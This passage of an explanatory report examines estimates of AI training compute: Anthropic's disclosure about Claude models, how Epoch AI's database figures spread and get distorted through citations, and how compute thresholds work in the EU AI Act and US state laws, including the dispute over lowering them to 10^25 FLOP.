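It is less clear whether the total includes synthetic data. Kaplan names it beside experiments as something that absorbs compute outside any single run, which suggests that Anthropic leaves it out, but he wasn't setting out a counting rule. The difference could be large. Producing text takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and token, so a model with 450 billion active parameters would use

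2 × 450 billion × 10 trillion = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

to write 10 trillion tokens. If the developer kept only a tenth of what the model wrote, 10 trillion usable tokens would cost 9 × 10^25. Adding that to Nesov's revised guess of 7.3 × 10^25 would bring Opus to 1.6 × 10^26, well over the limit. The European Commission's guidelines would require a developer to count this compute, including the rejected samples.

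The same doubt applies to larger models used as teachers. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been pretrained further with Mythos as its teacher. If so, Anthropic could truthfully report less than 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4.8 while leaving out the compute used to train Mythos, which would be several times as much. The Commission's guidelines allow this because they exempt the training of a parent model. Dario Amodei expressly denied that a larger model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither McCandlish nor Kaplan is reported to have said the same about the 2026 models.

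If Fable 5.2 continues the training of Fable 5, its total should include all the training since the first step, because that is the compute it took to make the model. A developer who counted only the training since the previous release would get a much lower number.

A limit on single runs is also weak evidence of what Anthropic spends. Its research and development compute cost $4.4 billion or more in the first half of 2026, enough for at least 30 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million each. A lack of money can't have kept most Claude models below the limit, and most of the budget probably went to the uses that Kaplan lists.

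### Anthropic's argument for a lower threshold

McCandlish published the figure as part of an argument about regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. If some of the most capable models are trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a law that relies only on that threshold may miss them. The statement helped Anthropic's case for a lower threshold and also presented the company as unusually efficient.

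These motives are a reason to read the wording closely, since they help explain why Anthropic disclosed an upper limit and mentioned frontier models without naming them. They are much weaker grounds for thinking the claim false. Anthropic has records that no outside estimator has, and a developer's legal duties may depend on the 10^26 figure, so a false statement about it would be dangerous. The lower threshold would also burden Anthropic. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that it could affect the company more than most developers, because it would cover more Claude models.

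That view rests on a second, much less certain claim, that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish can report from Anthropic's own records that outsiders overestimated Claude's compute, but he acknowledged that the company doesn't know how much other developers, such as OpenAI and Google, use. If those companies have made similar progress in efficiency, outside figures for their recent models may be too high as well.

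McCandlish said that disclosing even this much hurts Anthropic competitively, but that the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access to data comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could check the figure against the chip logs and report which models it covers and what Anthropic counted, without Anthropic having to publish more.

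## How one database supplies most published figures

The estimates for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude Opus 4 in the preceding sections come from Epoch AI's database of AI models, as do most compute figures published elsewhere. Epoch AI first compiled the data for a research report on compute trends. By November 2026 the database covered more than 3,700 models, from the 1950s onwards. Anyone may copy it for free if they credit Epoch AI, and charts, yearly reports, academic studies and investor presentations draw on it.

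### How an entry is made

Epoch AI runs an automated Google search for new models every week, and its staff add others by hand. Major models should be in its database within two weeks of release. If the developer has published the training compute, staff copy it. Otherwise, they estimate it. The entry records the method and a confidence label, and its notes explain the calculation.

A language model helps fill in one field, the number format used in training. When Epoch AI tested this on 192 models, 4% of the answers were wrong. A wrong format can double or halve an estimate based on hardware.

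Different methods can also give very different results for nearly the same training run. Google made both FLAN 137B and the chatbot LaMDA from one pretrained model, but an Epoch AI table lists 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for FLAN and 3.6 × 10^23 for LaMDA. Counting operations for the 2.49 trillion tokens in the dataset gives the higher figure, while the lower one matches the chip time Google reported. Google probably stopped training before the model had seen all the data, in which case FLAN's figure is more than five times too high.

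### Five months or six

The same table is the basis for Epoch AI's best-known trend. Epoch took 428 notable models released since 2010 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute. (A model counts as notable if, for example, it was highly cited, set a record on a benchmark or cost over a million dollars to train.) The text above the table gives growth of 4.4x a year. The results below it give 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. The two rates probably come from different versions of the data. To turn them into doubling times:

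12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 4.4 = 5.6 months

12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 4.7 = 5.4 months

One growth rate rounds to a doubling time of six months and the other to five, and both figures have become headlines. Epoch AI's database page said "roughly every six months" in September 2025, while Stanford HAI's 2025 report gave five months. The rounded figures are much further apart than the rates behind them. Doubling every six months is 4x growth a year, while doubling every five months is 5.3x, just above the top of Epoch's interval. Epoch's longer analysis of the trend recommends the range "4-5x/year", which corresponds to doubling every 5.2 to 6 months.

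The five-month version can be traced from Stanford's report to an article published in September 2026. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) introduces it with "Epoch estimates". The web page that summarises the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), changes this to "New research finds". Stanford HAI's highlights for policymakers (2025) state the doubling as a fact and name Epoch AI only as the source of a chart.

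Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) then credited the estimate to Stanford. The article is more careful than most. It names the 2025 edition, explains what "notable" means and warns that the rate doesn't apply to individual companies. But its summary changes "notable" models to "frontier" ones, and the article calculates that compute would grow 64-fold in 30 months, whereas growth of 4.4x a year would make it 41-fold.

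| Where the claim appears | Rate | Credited to | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend page | 4.4x or 4.7x a year | Its own data | 4.3x to 5.2x |
| Stanford's full report | Five months | Epoch AI | None |
| Stanford's web summary | Five months | "New research" | None |
| Stanford's policy highlights | Five months | Nobody, in the sentence itself | None |
| Space War | Five months | Stanford | None |

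A doubling time of five months was still reasonable in 2026, though for a different group of models. In a later summary, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a range of 4x to 6x. The Space War article didn't say whose estimate it was using, so its readers had no way to know this.

A trade magazine made a larger error within days of the Stanford report. In *AI's great compression*, Buntz (2025) wrote that compute for the largest training runs had historically doubled every three to four months, or grown 8x to 16x a year. That rate resembles the 3.4-month doubling time in a 2018 OpenAI analysis rather than the trend in the report he was describing.

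### What Stanford's report leaves out

Stanford HAI explains Epoch AI's estimation methods in a footnote, including the use of benchmark scores when nothing better is available, but doesn't identify in the main text which models this applies to. It reports that AlexNet, a well-documented image model from 2012, needed "an estimated" 470 petaFLOP (4.7 × 10^17 FLOP), and in the same paragraph that GPT-4o "required 38 billion petaFLOP", although Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4o figure from benchmark scores. Readers would conclude that the less certain figure was the firmer one. The chart beside it uses colour to separate language models from image models, so the estimate for GPT-4o looks as reliable as the one for GPT-3.

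The report also says, without the original qualification, that Gemini Ultra took around 100 days to train. Google has never published the length of the run. The report's text counts 186 notable Google models over the past decade, while its chart shows 187, perhaps because the two come from different versions of the database.

The report also says that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an estimated 374 billion tokens. OpenAI's paper gives 300 billion, drawn from a collection of 499 billion. At three-quarters of a word per token, 499 billion tokens is about 374 billion words. Epoch AI used to record the size of training datasets in words, counting repeated text only once, so Stanford almost certainly printed a word count as a token count.

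*Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the investment firm BOND, correctly labels its chart of dataset sizes "Number of Words" and cites Epoch AI, with the month, as its source. It puts growth at 260% a year, or 3.6x. Stanford, also citing Epoch AI, says datasets double every eight months, or grow 2.8x a year. A reader who saw both figures would not guess that they came from the same database, though they may cover different periods or sets of models.

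### Colouring the estimates

Our World in Data, a research website, shows more clearly where the numbers come from. Its interactive chart *Notable AI models* shows compute figures that developers reported in one colour and Epoch AI's estimates in another. The page reproduces Epoch's definitions of the methods and confidence labels, links to the code that processed the data, and gives the date the site retrieved the data, 26 November 2026. It also has an archived copy, so people who cite the chart can point to the version they used.

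The two colours hide some differences between entries. DeepSeek-V3's compute can be calculated from the parameter and token counts that the company published, but it has the same colour as GPT-4o's unless Epoch AI has classed it as reported. An entry also counts as reported even if reporting is only one of several methods listed for it. The page gives its last update as March 2025, twenty months before the retrieval date, so anyone citing the update date would make the data look much older than they are.

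The site's shorter pieces include fewer caveats. Giattino and Samborska write in *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months* that Gemini Ultra used 100 million times as much compute as AlexNet. They give no range and don't mention that Gemini's figure is an estimate.

### Corrections

Epoch AI asks readers to report mistakes by email. Its *Changelog* lists three sets of changes, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. They include changes to the definition of the confidence labels, the order of the columns and the formula for power draw. None records a new figure for a model, so someone who finds two values for the same model has to compare old copies of the data to work out which is newer.

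Such pairs are easy to find. The table compares the trend page with Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Trend page (FLOP) | List of large models (FLOP) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.3x |
| Inflection-2.5 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.25x |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.3x |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.3x |

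The first three differences are small for estimates of this kind, but the one for Movie Gen, Meta's video generator, is more serious. Epoch AI placed OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 above 10^25 FLOP partly because it thought Movie Gen was just below that level. But the trend page lists Movie Gen's video model at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If that figure is right, Sora and Veo 2 could have used several times as much training compute as Movie Gen and still fall short of 10^25.

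An entry can become outdated when a developer publishes new information, as happened with DeepSeek's R1. The trend page gives R1 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and V3, the model it was built on, 3.4 × 10^24. The difference matches Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 6 × 10^23 for R1's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later disclosed that all the additional training took 147,000 chip-hours, which is at most 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP at the chips' full 16-bit speed. At a more realistic utilisation of 35%, R1's total would be about 3.6 × 10^24. The newest model in the table dates from 5 September 2025, so Epoch may have compiled the table before DeepSeek published the hours.

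At least one revision reached the people who reuse the data. Epoch AI lowered its figure for Gemini Ultra from a reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^25 in time for Stanford's report of April 2024. Giattino and Samborska also used the lower figure, since 5 × 10^25 is 106 million times AlexNet's compute and 9 × 10^25 would be 191 million times. But both took their data after the change. A Stanford report printed before the change would still show the old figure, whereas Our World in Data's chart picks up corrections whenever the site downloads the data again.

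### Two figures for GPT-4.5

The largest disagreement in the table can be tested, because Epoch AI also estimated GPT-4.5's chips and training time for its study of OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI wrote there that it had better evidence for these than for the compute itself. The evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Multiplying the low ends of its ranges for H100s and days, and then the high ends, gives:

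40,000 × 90 × 24 = 86 million chip-hours

100,000 × 165 × 24 = 396 million chip-hours

With 16-bit arithmetic and utilisation of 30% in the low case and 50% in the high case, these give 9.2 × 10^25 and 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The inputs are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are independent, adding the squares of the errors' logarithms narrows the result to between 1.4 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, with a midpoint of about 2.6 × 10^26.

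The trend page's 2.1 × 10^26 is well inside that range, but 6.4 × 10^25 is below the lowest case. For the lower figure to be right, OpenAI would have had to use the fewest chips for the shortest time and run them at only 21% of their rated speed. With the middle values for chips and time, the chips would have run at 10% of their rated speed.

The higher figure also fits better with Epoch AI's comparison of Claude Opus 4 to both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, because those two are only 1.7 times apart on the trend page. Any work that uses 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 needs correcting.

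### Many citations, one estimate

A single shared database has advantages. When an estimator publishes the inputs, others can repeat the calculation, as with GPT-4.5, and a mistake needs correcting in only one place. If Stanford, Our World in Data and BOND each made their own estimates, they would probably start from the same leaks and press reports, with less time to check them. Epoch AI's labels and notes also give far more information than most people include when they copy its numbers.

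If a Stanford report, Our World in Data and a news article all give 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, they are repeating one estimate, though a reader could mistake them for independent confirmation. Trends have the same problem. Epoch AI states that its growth rate assumes the individual estimates are unbiased, and comparing that rate with another chart drawn from the same database does not test the assumption.

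Epoch AI's data is also used for questions that have little to do with compute. Stanford counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, but these counts depend on which models Epoch noticed and judged notable. Epoch identified no notable model developed solely by universities that year, and Stanford warns in a footnote that this doesn't mean there were none.

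### Less to estimate from

Epoch AI can only work with what developers reveal. Luccioni and colleagues checked 754 notable models from Epoch's database for environmental data, and much of their information about the models also came from the database. Between 2010 and 2018, no developer reported energy use or emissions, and only 17% of models came with enough data for outsiders to estimate them. Openness improved until 2022 and then declined. Luccioni and colleagues also checked the 20 models used most on OpenRouter in May 2025. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came with environmental figures, and three others came with enough information for an estimate.

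*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline. It scored 13 developers on 100 questions about their data, computing, models and users. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall may be partly due to changes in the index, since the researchers had rewritten the questions and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. But some developers clearly became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its main model, along with its energy use and emissions. A year later it reported none of these, though it still had one of the three highest scores.

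By the end of 2026, few of the leading models had published compute figures. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of the notable models are missing from Our World in Data's chart because they have no estimate. On a timeline of the leading models, none had a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year had even a rough estimate by Epoch AI.

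### The appeal to publish compute

Ritchie and two colleagues at Our World in Data responded on 7 December 2026 by publicly asking AI companies to publish the training compute of every model (Bachler, 2026, *AI leaders say they want transparency*). They quote Sam Altman's September promise that OpenAI would be "extremely transparent" and a similar statement by Dario Amodei. They argue that reporting on security incidents or risk tests takes time to set up, but that companies already have their compute figures and could release them at once.

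They want the figures so they can learn why AI is improving. If most of the progress comes from larger training runs, shortages of chips, electricity and building permits could slow it down. If it comes mainly from better methods, which they call "know-how", those shortages would matter much less, and governments might have little time to react. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributes without knowing how much compute each model took to train.

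The appeal came three days after Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. An upper limit for unnamed models doesn't meet the request, because charting the models requires a number for each. The measurements Anthropic had proposed in September don't meet it either, because they cover how a company divides its compute but not how much any particular model used.

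Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, objected that companies would count compute differently and that an operation on an old chip is not equivalent to one on a new chip. The difference between chips is a reason to publish the hardware and number format as well. The difference in counting is more serious, because a developer could report a much smaller total by leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a larger parent model. But companies could state their counting rules beside the total, and even a twofold or threefold difference caused by those rules would be small compared with Epoch AI's range for a Speculative estimate. Ritchie also points out that companies already need to know their training compute for their reports to regulators.

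## Effects on legal compute thresholds

Laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to determine which AI models need extra safety precautions. Compute is convenient because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Developers can classify their own models from internal records, but legislators, journalists and researchers have only outside estimates for working out which models a threshold covers and how many.

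### The thresholds

| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | In force | None |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force | More duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $500 million in revenue |
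| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More duties above $500 million in revenue |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The Act's introductory notes count pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total.

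President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order had no rule on whether later fine-tuning counted toward the thresholds. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

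California's SB 53 is more specific about which compute counts. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI laws, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It must then publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

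The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, used a different test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same compute and revenue figures in the Illinois law.

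### How lawmakers chose the numbers

When negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission explained in a set of questions and answers that the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Unless OpenAI had privately told the Commission how much compute it used to train GPT-4, that statement depended on outside estimates, which lead back to leaks and rumours. The Commission may not have derived the threshold itself from those estimates.

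Executive Order 14110 doesn't explain its choice of 10^26. The number was nearly five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, so the order seems aimed at the next generation of models. State legislators probably took the threshold from the order, because the California act contains the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also uses it to describe the Illinois law. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had also used 10^26. So the agreement between these laws is weak evidence that several groups of experts chose the number independently.

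According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added the revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. They later raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, and excluded models below the compute threshold.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. A threshold that turns out to be wrong will therefore stay in place until legislators vote to change it. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer.

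### What developers have to count

The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers use either operation counting or the hardware method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 10^25 FLOP, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. For any reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be above or below the 10^25 threshold.

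Outside estimates are much less precise, since even those with Epoch AI's highest confidence label can be off by a factor of 3. For Llama 3.1 405B, the different methods gave figures within 17% of each other, so Meta could have used any of them.

For most developers, the choice of what to include will matter more than the 30%. SB 53 has no explicit counterpart to the guidelines' rules on synthetic data and parent models, so a developer could reasonably report a lower total in California than in the EU for the same model.

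California counts operations without adjusting for their precision, as is usual, so training on a chip that runs twice as fast in an 8-bit format can reach the threshold in half the time.

Under a separate Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company is modifying a systemic-risk model and doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a developer doesn't disclose that its model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a company modifying that model can therefore take on these duties at a tenth of the usual limit.

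Neither system makes the compute total public. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold, and the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models. The list would show which models are covered but not how far they exceed the threshold.

In California, the report that accompanies a new frontier model must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, but not its compute. The existence of a report doesn't show that a model is above the threshold either, because the law accepts an ordinary model card as a report, and developers also publish model cards for models below the threshold.

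### The probability that GPT-4 exceeds 10^25

Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is about twice the European threshold. Whether that is a comfortable margin depends on the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose the errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the centre. For a range of a factor of 10, the calculation in base-10 logarithms is

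standard deviation = log(10) ÷ 1.645 = 0.608

distance from the threshold = log(2.1) ÷ 0.608 = 0.53 standard deviations

In a bell curve, 70% of the area lies above a point 0.53 standard deviations below the centre. The table gives results for all three of Epoch AI's ranges and for the American threshold.

| 90% range | Chance that GPT-4 exceeds 10^25 | Chance that it exceeds 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
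| Within 3x | 87% | 1% |
| Within 10x | 70% | 13% |
| Within 31x | 64% | 23% |

Greater uncertainty moves both probabilities towards 50%. With the widest range, an article that says GPT-4 is above the European threshold has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong, even though the central estimate is twice the threshold. With the same range, GPT-4 has nearly a one-in-four chance of exceeding 10^26, though few people would claim that it does.

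Epoch AI's label for GPT-4 corresponds to the 31x range, but other evidence makes training compute below 5 × 10^24 or above 10^26 unlikely. If those limits are treated as a 90% range, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 4.5, and the chance that GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 is 79%. The central estimate may also be too low. If it is raised to 3.5 × 10^25, which is closer to what NVIDIA's chief executive implied, the chance is 81% even with the 10x range.

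These percentages describe what outsiders know. OpenAI has the training logs and can classify the model without any of this arithmetic.

### Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25

The best public measure of how many models the European threshold covers is Epoch AI's list of 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch believed another 22, including the video generators Kling and Seedance, were below that level but could not confidently rule them out. For some of the 22, the range of the estimate crosses the threshold, and for others Epoch had too little information to make an estimate.

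The precision grades indicate how certain it is that each of the 33 models belongs on the list. The list gives no numerical ranges for the grades, so the last column of the table uses assumed ranges of 3x, 10x and 31x to calculate each model's chance of belonging, and adds up those chances.

| Grade | Models | With a compute figure | Figure no more than twice the threshold | Expected number above 10^25 |
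|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7.3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | 14 | 5 | 10.0 |
| Speculative | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Total | 33 | 25 | 9 | 19.0 |

On these assumptions, about six of the 25 models with figures would be below the threshold. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the high-precision figures are accurate to better than a factor of 3. For example, Inflection AI directly reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. But the AI Act applies to models above 10^25 FLOP, so that rounded total doesn't show whether Inflection-2 is over the threshold.

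Some of the 22 excluded models may be above the threshold. If each has a one-in-four chance, five or six would be, which would roughly offset the models wrongly included among the 25. The total of 33 can therefore be about right even if several of the names are wrong. This makes the list more reliable for estimating how many models a threshold covers than for checking whether it covers a particular model.

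Epoch AI's list of 33 models includes only publicly disclosed ones and doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. Epoch expected the EU to take a similar approach to versions that didn't significantly change the original model's risk. One of the models, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch listed it.

Most importantly, the newest models on the list, such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, came out in May 2025. The list is missing Grok 4, GPT-5 and everything from 2026, so anyone who cites its count of models above 10^25 FLOP as current is using a figure that is a year and a half old.

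The list includes only two candidates for the American threshold of 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI's range for Opus 4 is centred on the threshold. The higher of Epoch's two figures for GPT-4.5 would make it a third. The number of models above 10^26 in mid-2025 is therefore one, two or three, depending on which figures a reader chooses.

Lawyers give their clients counts of the models above a legal threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that "only a handful" of models exceed 10^26 operations, and cites analysts' projections that the number will grow rapidly. Developers don't publish enough to make such a count from company records alone. The firm also notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a wrong count can mislead companies far outside California.

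### The dispute over a lower threshold

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a tenth of California's threshold. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the draft put the company's existing policy proposals into legislative language.

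David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, immediately objected to the bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post on X, in which he asked "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

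Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. Four days later, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

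Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. The two complaints are compatible, since a low threshold covers more models but doesn't determine how strict the duties are.

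The word "threshold" also caused some confusion. Cimino defended the draft's "risk threshold" by saying it came directly from California law. He can't have meant the compute threshold, because California's is ten times higher than the draft's. He presumably meant the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, which in SB 53 is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage.

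### The missing source for 10^27

EconoTimes gives no source for the figure of 10^27 FLOP and names no model that reached it. The highest figure on Epoch AI's list is less than half as large. The 10^27 figure could come from rounding Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 to the nearest power of ten, or from extending the growth trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 would have a successor trained with 10^27 by late 2026. Neither method would estimate the training compute of an actual 2026 model.

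A training run of that size is possible. At $2 per H100-hour, it would cost about $1.4 billion, nearly three times Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, but the largest developers could afford it. Newer chips would need fewer hours.

McCandlish's statement undermines Sacks's use of the figure. Sacks treated 10^27 FLOP as the level of leading models in general, but one leading developer says that some of its frontier models took less than a tenth of that. The statement doesn't disprove the figure, because it covers only Claude and doesn't rule out larger Claude models. If OpenAI, Google or xAI has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, Sacks and McCandlish could both be right.

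The effect of lowering a legal threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP depends on how much compute it takes to train the leading models. If they take 10^27 FLOP, the higher threshold already covers them by a wide margin, and lowering it mainly adds weaker models. If some of them take 7 × 10^25, lowering it brings in models that the law was meant to cover.

### Scope and the burden on smaller firms

The arithmetic partly supports Sacks's objection about cost. At $2 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million on H100s, or about $17 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP. A well-funded start-up can pay that, but most could not pay the $140 million needed for 10^26 FLOP. The price of reaching a fixed threshold falls as chips improve, which is presumably why Sacks wrote "eventually". He also argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily, so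 the rules could protect them from competition.

Adding a revenue test addresses much of this objection. Under California's law, a start-up that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has to file only the basic reports until its revenue passes $500 million. The same design with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would put the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. Smaller companies would still have some paperwork, and a successful start-up could pass the revenue limit long before it had a large compliance staff.

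Anthropic bases its argument for the lower threshold on gains in training efficiency. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a fixed threshold allows ten times as much effective compute after about two years. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would need about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026. Anthropic's proposed threshold is above that figure, so even it would be looser than the order's threshold was at signing.

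Many people ranked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 alongside the best American models in early 2025. Both took well under 10^25 FLOP to train, so the lower threshold would also have excluded them.

The two sides disagree partly because they want the threshold to do different things. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, but one meant to identify models with a particular dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient. Sacks assumes the first purpose when he asks about "the frontier", while Anthropic's efficiency argument fits the second.

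In SB 53, California's legislators said they wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies", but also recognised that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Anthropic's disclosure is a problem for the present threshold whether it is meant to track the frontier or catastrophic risk, because the models disclosed were at the frontier but below 10^26.

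Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, but the required reports on new models and safety incidents cover only its frontier models. If McCandlish is right, the law doesn't require Anthropic to make such reports for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, although it can publish them voluntarily.

International agreements that rely on compute have a similar problem. backslashN considered what Anthropic's statement meant for Plan A, a proposal under which governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, while developers shared their improvements in training methods. One reader, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute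 the dangerous abilities need, which nobody outside the companies knows.

### Criteria other than compute

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Legislators and companies have since proposed several ways to supplement or replace compute thresholds.

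Cost is the most common measure used alongside compute in legal thresholds. SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* has the developer calculate this cost from the average market price of cloud computing when the fine-tuning starts. The calculation requires an hourly price as well as the amount of compute, and published prices for the same chip can differ by half or more.

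Company size is easier to check than training compute. A proposed Californian ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several measures of company size alongside the 10^26 FLOP threshold. They include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, $500 million in yearly revenue from AI or in research spending, and more than 500 employees working on AI. Investors and reporters can often find these figures. However, the figures can't show which of a company's models is dangerous, and a small company with an unusually efficient method would fall below the size thresholds.

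Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring ability than compute does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each developer not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures of this kind but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much stronger 3.7 Sonnet the same.

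Officials could also decide case by case. A federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models contains no compute figure, according to Crowell & Moring, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. This avoids relying on an outdated number, but a developer can't calculate in advance whether the scheme will cover its model. The EU has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but also lets the Commission designate models below it.

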